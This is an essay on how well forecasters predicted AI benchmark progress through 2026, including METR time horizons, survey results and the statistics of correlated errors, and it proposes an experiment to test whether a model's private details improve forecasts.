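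The last result is ambiguous because AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper unaided. Cotra thought AI had beaten the forecast in spirit.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected, but the number of tasks AI could already do doesn't establish that. If the probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. About 60% of the time between the forecast and the deadline had passed, so at a steady rate we would expect two or three of the easier tasks by then, which is what Cotra found. The judgement rests mainly on mathematics, where progress was well ahead, and on how close some of the unfinished tasks looked. Cotra also points out that tasks chosen because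 they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

### Forecasters who expected less than the trend

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its forecasts have mostly been too low. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

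In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

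Simple extrapolation would have given a higher forecast. Even with METR's slowest doubling time of 196 days, 1.5 hours in April grows to 3.7 hours by the end of December. With the 131-day doubling time since 2023, it grows to 5.8 hours. All three groups were therefore implicitly predicting that progress would slow down.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes making such errors as a forecaster. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, as the median respondent in the AI Digest survey had predicted the previous winter. Todd hadn't known whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the earlier rate, and often chose a forecast halfway between the two.

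Such a compromise can be reasonable. The two trends on the ECI differ by 7.2 points a year, so a forecast halfway between them is off by 3.6 points after a year, whichever trend continues, while choosing one trend gives an error of either zero or 7.2 points. If the trends are equally likely, the average error is the same, but the compromise avoids the larger miss. Once the evidence starts to favour one trend, continuing to split the difference gives a larger average error than choosing that trend.

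Todd also misjudged the scale of the scores, treating an increase from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%. On the logit scale, the first increase is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, which made later forecasts more accurate. For example, Todd forecast that the 80% time horizon would be 6 hours at the end of 2026, and this seemed on track in October.

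Some forecasters had no suitable trend to extend. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. This specific reason for doubting that success on benchmarks would carry over now looks wrong.

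Forecasters erred in both directions. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, although Todd notes that it describes the single course its authors considered most likely. They thought delays were more likely than even faster progress, so their median dates were later than those in the scenario.

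### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. The survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Responses closed on 25 January. The questions concern the end of December, so the survey as a whole can't be scored yet.

One of its questions asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizons. The prediction-market site Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March 2026, that market gave a 36% chance to less than 3.5 months, 17% to between 3.5 and 4 months, and 46% to longer times (figures are rounded). The median was just under 4 months. In November, METR reported about 3.6 months. The forecast looks good, but it was hardly an independent prediction of how 2026 would go, because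 the fit behind METR's figure also includes models from earlier years that traders could already see.

### Whether model details helped anyone

These forecasts provide much less evidence than the number of forecasters suggests. All 421 respondents to the 2025 survey were predicting the same five benchmark results, from the same year. The results were also related, because better reasoning and coding raised several of the scores at once. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with each other, they contain about as much information as

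n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With five questions and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.7.

Success in one year can therefore reflect a general tendency to predict high or low. The staff of the AI Futures Project did well in the 2025 survey, with Jonas Vollmer tenth and Thomas Larsen sixteenth out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, where the median forecast was too low. Vollmer's worst forecast was on SWE-bench and Larsen's was on RE-Bench, in both cases because they predicted too much progress. Anyone who expected faster progress than most people did would show this pattern, even without special knowledge of the models. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

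None of these exercises compared people who knew a model's details with similar people who didn't. Forecasters chose what to read, and most were predicting the best score from any laboratory rather than the score of a particular model. The closest to a controlled comparison is Shan and colleagues' test, in which AI forecasters ranked systems almost as well from their names alone as from full descriptions. The test doesn't show how well human experts could forecast with details that developers keep private.

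A proper test of whether model-specific details improve forecasts would randomly divide forecasters into three groups before each of many releases. The first group would see only the release date, estimated compute and past scores of other models. The second would also learn who the developer was, and the third would learn all of this plus the architecture, data mix and post-training recipe. Reassigning people between releases would keep a few skilled forecasters from skewing the results. Everyone would predict the same benchmarks, with the reasoning setting, number of attempts and agent software fixed in advance, and the researchers would compare each group's forecasts with a simple trend line.

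The third group must not see any of the new model's scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few scores greatly improve predictions of the rest, so even an accidental hint could make the recipe look more useful than it is. Developers would also have to share confidential details before release, which is probably the main practical obstacle.

The number of models matters more than the number of forecasters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two groups' average errors, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need roughly

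(2.8 × s / d)²

models, where s is the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Suppose the group with only aggregate information has an average error of 8 points and s is 3 points. If details reduce the error by 20%, or 1.6 points, 28 models are enough. If they reduce it by 10%, close to the 11% that Liu and colleagues found for MMLU, the test needs about 110, and more if models from the same developer tend to produce similar errors.

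A laboratory could run a smaller version without revealing anything. Before each evaluation, it could ask staff who know the recipe to record a forecast, and ask colleagues on other teams to record one using only public information. OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-4's coding results before training finished, so recording forecasts in advance is feasible. A single laboratory would need years to release enough models to detect a small benefit from knowing the recipe, unless it also included the many intermediate versions that it tests but never releases.
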